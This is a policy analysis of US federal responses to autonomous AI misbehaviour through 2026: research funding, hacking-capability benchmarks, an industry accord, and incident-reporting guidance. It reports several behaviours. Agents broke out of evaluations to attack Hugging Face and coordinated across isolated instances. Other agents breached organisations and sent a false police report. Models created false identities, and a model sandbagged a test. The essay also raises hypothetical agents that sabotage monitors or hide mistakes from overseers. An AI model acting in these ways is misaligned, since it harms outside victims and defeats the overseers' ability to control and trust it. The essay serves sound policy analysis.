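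AI Forge is arguably the federal government's strongest commitment to alignment research in these years. In his October 2024 memorandum, Biden told eight agencies to prioritise research on AI safety but did not create a specific programme. AI Forge has a budget and a published agenda that lists misalignment as a reason to distrust an agent. It also offers university researchers access to the most advanced models and the computing power to study them, which few could otherwise afford. DARPA deserves part of the credit, because the White House's passage in the Action Plan was much vaguer about what control meant.

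The opposite view is that research money without tests or duties changes little, because no company has to use the results. If a university team finds a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its aims, a developer can ignore it and release the model anyway. However, AI Forge requires permissive licences for most of what it funds, so cost should not deter many companies that want to use the results.

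Requiring a test does little good, however, until a good test exists. DARPA warns that today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how agents will perform in real use, and that some agents can game them. If the White House had required every model to pass a control test in July 2025, companies might have worked hard to pass one that measured very little. It was right to start with research for the parts of the problem that nobody yet knows how to measure.

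That argument doesn't excuse having no plan for what happens after the research succeeds. DARPA hopes its results will help officials decide which systems to certify and deploy, but AI Forge cannot make them use those results. The Federation of American Scientists had argued for a more direct link. Agencies would favour interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes uses, and sign agreements with companies and research groups to examine critical systems. Companies would then have a commercial reason to adopt the research, at least for models they hoped to sell to the government.

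## Can tests for weapons and hacking capability catch a system that acts on its own?

The government's tests mostly measure how well a model can hack or help with weapons, though AI Forge may eventually give officials good tests for autonomous misbehaviour. In June 2026, Trump made hacking skill the only criterion for a new category of powerful models. Within two months, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Those incidents show fairly clearly the uses and limits of testing for hacking skill.

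### The case for capability tests

The best argument for relying on capability tests is that the result does not depend on who gives the order. If an agent breaks into a practice network when a tester tells it to, its developer knows it could do serious damage, whether on a criminal's orders or on its own. The developer can then take precautions against both dangers, such as disconnecting the agent's computers from the internet.

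Capability tests are also much cheaper. The tester orders the attack, so every run produces information, whereas someone measuring propensity has to wait for conduct that may be very rare. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 ordinary office tasks and it never tries to break into anything. If the model's true rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no attempts would still be

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 5%

so the tester can't confidently rule out a rate that high. A company that then gave the model 100,000 tasks could face up to 300 attempts. A few dozen runs on a practice network might be enough to show that the model couldn't break in at all.

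Officials and companies have also acted on findings about what models can do. Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding software flaws, and in April 2026 the company announced that it would give the model only to selected partners, so they could strengthen their defences first. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking capabilities. Neither step depended on evidence that the model would misbehave on its own.

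### What a hacking score leaves out

A capability test can give two very different models the same score. Suppose that each of two models breaks into a practice network half the time when told to. On ordinary work, the first tries an unrequested break-in once in a million tasks and the second once in a thousand. If both succeed as often in real attacks as in practice, the expected number of successful break-ins over 100,000 tasks is

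first model: 100,000 × 0.000001 × 0.5 = 0.05

second model: 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 50

An official who saw only the test scores would treat the two models alike. That might be acceptable if the precautions were strict enough to contain the second model, but such precautions would be needlessly burdensome for the first.

An AI system can also cause harm without hacking or weapons. A company might ask an agent to write the software that monitors its other agents, and the agent might leave a gap in it. Or the company might ask a model to look for flaws in a newer model, and it might deliberately do the job badly. In both cases the work looks finished, and even a model that is mediocre at hacking could do this because it has permission to do the work.

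A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to do well. In experiments published in December 2024, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. A model that recognised a hacking test and did the same might avoid the scrutiny that a high score brings. Testers can partly guard against this by retraining the model to bring out its full ability, or by comparing its score with those on related tasks. A model that writes excellent programs but can't exploit a simple flaw should be tested further. Deliberate underperformance does not seem to have been the main problem in 2026, when developers already knew that their best models could hack.

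### Four cases

To compare what the government's main documents covered, imagine an insurance company that uses an AI agent to process claims.

In the first case, a thief takes over an employee's account and tells the agent to break into a hospital's network and copy patient records. In the second, a manager asks the agent to review late claims, and it emails the customers to cancel their policies, using only the access it already has. In the third, the agent needs to confirm a diagnosis with the hospital, and when the hospital is slow to reply, the agent breaks into its network. In the fourth, the agent writes weekly reports for the managers who supervise it and hides its mistakes, and the managers stop checking its work.

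| Case | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | National security memorandum (October 2024) | AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker directs the model | Yes, in the definition and the reporting duty | Yes, in tests by the NSA and US AISI | Yes, in CAISI's tests | Yes, in the benchmark and in a section on crime |
| The model exceeds a legitimate task | Only its ability to use tools | Perhaps, as "system autonomy" | Perhaps, as a system that "fails" | No |
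| The model hacks unasked | Only its skill | Only its skill | Only its skill | Only its skill |
| The model undermines oversight without hacking | In the definition, but with no agency assigned to it | Perhaps, as "system autonomy" | Not among the risks to test, though control is a research priority | No |

All four documents cover the thief and the skill behind the third case. Their coverage of that skill is the best evidence for the view that capability tests are enough. But none of the documents required anyone to find out how often a model would break in without being asked.

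The second and fourth cases lost coverage over time. The June 2026 order covers neither, because the agent in those cases might have no hacking skill.

### A category based on hacking alone

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after months of argument within his administration. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), some officials feared that advanced models would speed up cyberattacks, while others feared that safety reviews would stifle innovation. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had made the concern about cyberattacks more urgent. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days to examine a model, but the final order gives it up to 30.

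The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA then decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer that agrees to take part lets the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and works with officials to choose those partners. Mondaq notes that the order has no criteria for choosing them. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

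A separate section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". It mentions AI agents only as tools that somebody employs. This fits the thief at the insurance company but not the agent that broke into the hospital's network unasked, because the main federal hacking statute, which the order cites, generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally.

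Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't train a model on its questions, but outsiders also can't check what it measures. Agencies could have added tests of propensity, but the order covers only capabilities, and the White House has revealed very little about the rest of the scheme.

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The administration had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

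Even a perfect benchmark would not solve the problem of timing. The order lets a developer ask whether a model still under development qualifies, but it ties the review period to the model's release to partners. A model can do harm before then, while its developer is training or testing it, and several did in 2026.

### What agents did in 2026

The largest known incident took place from 11 to 13 July, when OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. To METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's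 scorer worked.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

The two companies' cases may differ in kind. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test, so they presumably had orders to break into something, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so that attack was autonomous misbehaviour. Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, so some of its breaches may be closer to the first section's accident, in which an agent with an out-of-date address list attacked the wrong company. Whether they are depends on what the agents had reason to believe about their targets.

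Other incidents required little or no hacking. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The department processed none of them, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says the agents used a public form and did not compromise its systems. *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, says an Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a report of a murder that had not happened, and the company took more than two months to notify the police.

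TRT Haber also reports a UK AISI finding that, in a test, Mythos 5 created false identities on its own, contacted real people, and tried to add malicious code to a widely used open-source project. The institute called it the most serious documented case of AI deception. The finding is also evidence that a government tester can look for and find unrequested conduct before the research on better tests is complete.

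The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins give some support to both sides of the argument about capability tests. The developers knew these models could hack. OpenAI was testing that skill when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had already treated an earlier version of Mythos as too dangerous for general release. A benchmark like the NSA's would very likely have flagged some of these models.

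But the usual response to a high hacking score is to restrict who can use the model, and that did not stop agents that the developers were running themselves. The score would have helped only if the developers had also treated it as a reason to contain the models more tightly in their own tests. They could have done so without knowing exactly how likely the agents were to try to break out, by assuming that any model able to do it might try.

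The Hugging Face attack also shows why propensity is hard to measure one agent at a time. The calculation about 100,000 tasks treated each task as separate, but these agents were in contact, and more than half of them joined in. A tester watching one agent work alone might have seen nothing unusual, or might have seen an attempt but badly underestimated how far it would spread.

Capability tests are least likely to catch cases like the visa applications and the false murder report, because a model that had failed every hacking exercise could have filled in the same public form or sent the same message. The harm in these cases was small, and the government has good reason to care more about attacks on infrastructure. But an agent that can send messages could mislead the police during a real emergency, and a hacking benchmark would not detect that risk.

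### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The companies agreed to have controls that make sure their technology "behaves as intended". They also agreed to add an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members to check that the controls work.

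The controls are to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The June order's review does not apply during training. The companies would have broken the promise if it had been in force in July.

However, the accord links alignment monitoring to "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", the same three subjects, in the same order, that Lutnick gave CAISI in June 2025. The word "like" leaves room for others, but a company could read the promise as asking it to look for misaligned behaviour mainly where weapons and hacking are involved. Under that reading, the promise might not cover an agent that hid its own mistakes in a weekly report.

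The companies also have a lot of freedom in carrying out the accord. It does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor at one company might give agents ordinary work and watch for trouble, while an auditor at another might only confirm that the company keeps logs. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn the promises into law as the technology develops.

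The day after the signing, Reuters reported that a Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The commission enforces consumer protection and competition law. It can bring a case against a company for misleading customers about its product's safety, and the customers' losses would matter more than whether a person or an agent had caused them. But an inquiry does not create a rule for other developers to follow.

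### A task force asks for reports

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", and that he blamed "negative forces" when the head of Anthropic raised the issue of loss of control.

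His task force took the incidents more seriously. On 10 October, according to TRT Haber, it told AI companies to immediately report agents that had got out of control or face the consequences. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The force called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but according to UA.News it did not specify how it would monitor compliance or the penalties companies might face.

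This demand probably had no legal force of its own. A week later, Clayton said the task force was still considering mandatory reporting. When the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, it did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. The companies have good reasons to comply anyway, since the people asking include the chairman of the commission that is investigating them and a senior official at the Pentagon, which buys their products.

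In the interview that MeriTalk reports, Clayton said of a developer whose agent hacks a website, "If your product does that, you are responsible." By this standard, a developer can't excuse itself by showing that it never told the agent to do it. Kupor made a similar argument in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He pointed to existing product liability laws and said companies that believe they can't control what they release should take those laws seriously. He also wanted the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims instead of accepting them.

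Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent unrequested break-ins without anyone having to explain why a model attempted one. It works less well when the victim never finds out who was responsible, or when the harm is too large for the developer to pay for. The reporting system Michael is to build matters in those cases because it is meant to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A jailbreak is normally misuse, but a breach can be misuse or the model acting on its own, so the system will be much more informative if companies have to state whether anyone instructed the model.

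The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risk. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Every document since 2023 has covered the first two. The third is an obvious place to discuss systems that act on their own, although "control" could also mean a company's control over who uses its model. The task force has 120 days to make its own recommendations, so they are due about 12 February 2027 if the count began with the charter.

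### The first definition of a control incident

The clearest federal language on autonomous misbehaviour came on 16 October, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which defines a control incident by an agent's significant "uninstructed" actions. NIST was already working on the subject in May, when Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides that starts from the Action Plan's passage on what to do "if systems fail".

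The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the new term, "control incident", refers to an incident in which the AI system is the source, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The guidance includes examples outside hacking, such as making unauthorised payments, operating physical machinery in unauthorised ways and contacting outsiders without permission. The last seems to fit the false murder report, and the first two would be hard to detect with a hacking benchmark. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that carried a foreseeable risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

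The guidance tells developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A developer that expects this will build tight limits around a capable agent without waiting for proof that it is inclined to misbehave, as OpenAI and Anthropic needed to do in July. The agencies single out the copying of model weights as a concern. A federal document therefore again covers self-replication, the closest the 2023 commitments came to autonomous misbehaviour, this time with the question of whether the agent was instructed to do it. Executive Gov reports that a task group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, in NIST's research consortium, gave feedback on the text.

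Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the voluntary practices the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments where developers test models. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One practice calls for coordination with affected parties, but companies don't have to follow it, and the Philadelphia police waited more than two months.

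Misuse remains a policy concern. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to make sure that American AI is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department means foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters. Prosecutors naturally focus on such actors because they need a person to charge.

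In the latest step, the White House task force and the six companies that had signed the accord met on 3 December and set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the main ones. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas". By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and will aim to have held a first meeting of each board committee. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but they don't set a standard for how good the monitoring has to be.

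### A shift from safety to security?

On 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, the Congressional Research Service described an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, and thought that Executive Order 14409 continued that shift. It also compared covered frontier models to dual-use goods such as lasers and sensors, which countries control because of what a buyer might do with them.

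Nobody seems to have replied to this directly, but others stressed different aspects of the order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation". That description overlooks CAISI's agreements with three developers a month earlier, though the NSA's formal role was new. In *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*, Rocco welcomed the order on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation as one of the strongest federal actions so far on cybersecurity and the national security risks of frontier models. Both readings are compatible with the Research Service's, because a government can examine models more closely while looking for fewer kinds of danger.

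The Research Service was right about the June order, but its contrast gives too much credit to the order Trump had revoked, which had led to little work on autonomous misbehaviour. Trump's own national security memorandum, signed three days after the June order, requires that the AI systems security agencies adopt be steerable and controllable.

Crowell & Moring thinks the White House "went in the other direction" in September, from government scrutiny of models in June to companies policing themselves. That is a fair description of who does the checking, but the list of things to check grew. The June order covers only hacking skill, while the September accord adds alignment and unintended access.

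The incidents also make the line between safety and security harder to draw. Hugging Face needed the same defences against OpenAI's agents as it would against criminals, so the June order's programmes for finding and fixing software flaws could protect companies like it from both. But the Research Service defines security as protecting AI from external threats, and in July the threat came from the AI itself. The October guidance addresses this by applying methods that security staff already use, such as monitoring, containment and incident reports, to the agent. These methods should work reasonably well on an agent that breaks into a network, but they may not raise an alert when an agent quietly does its work badly.
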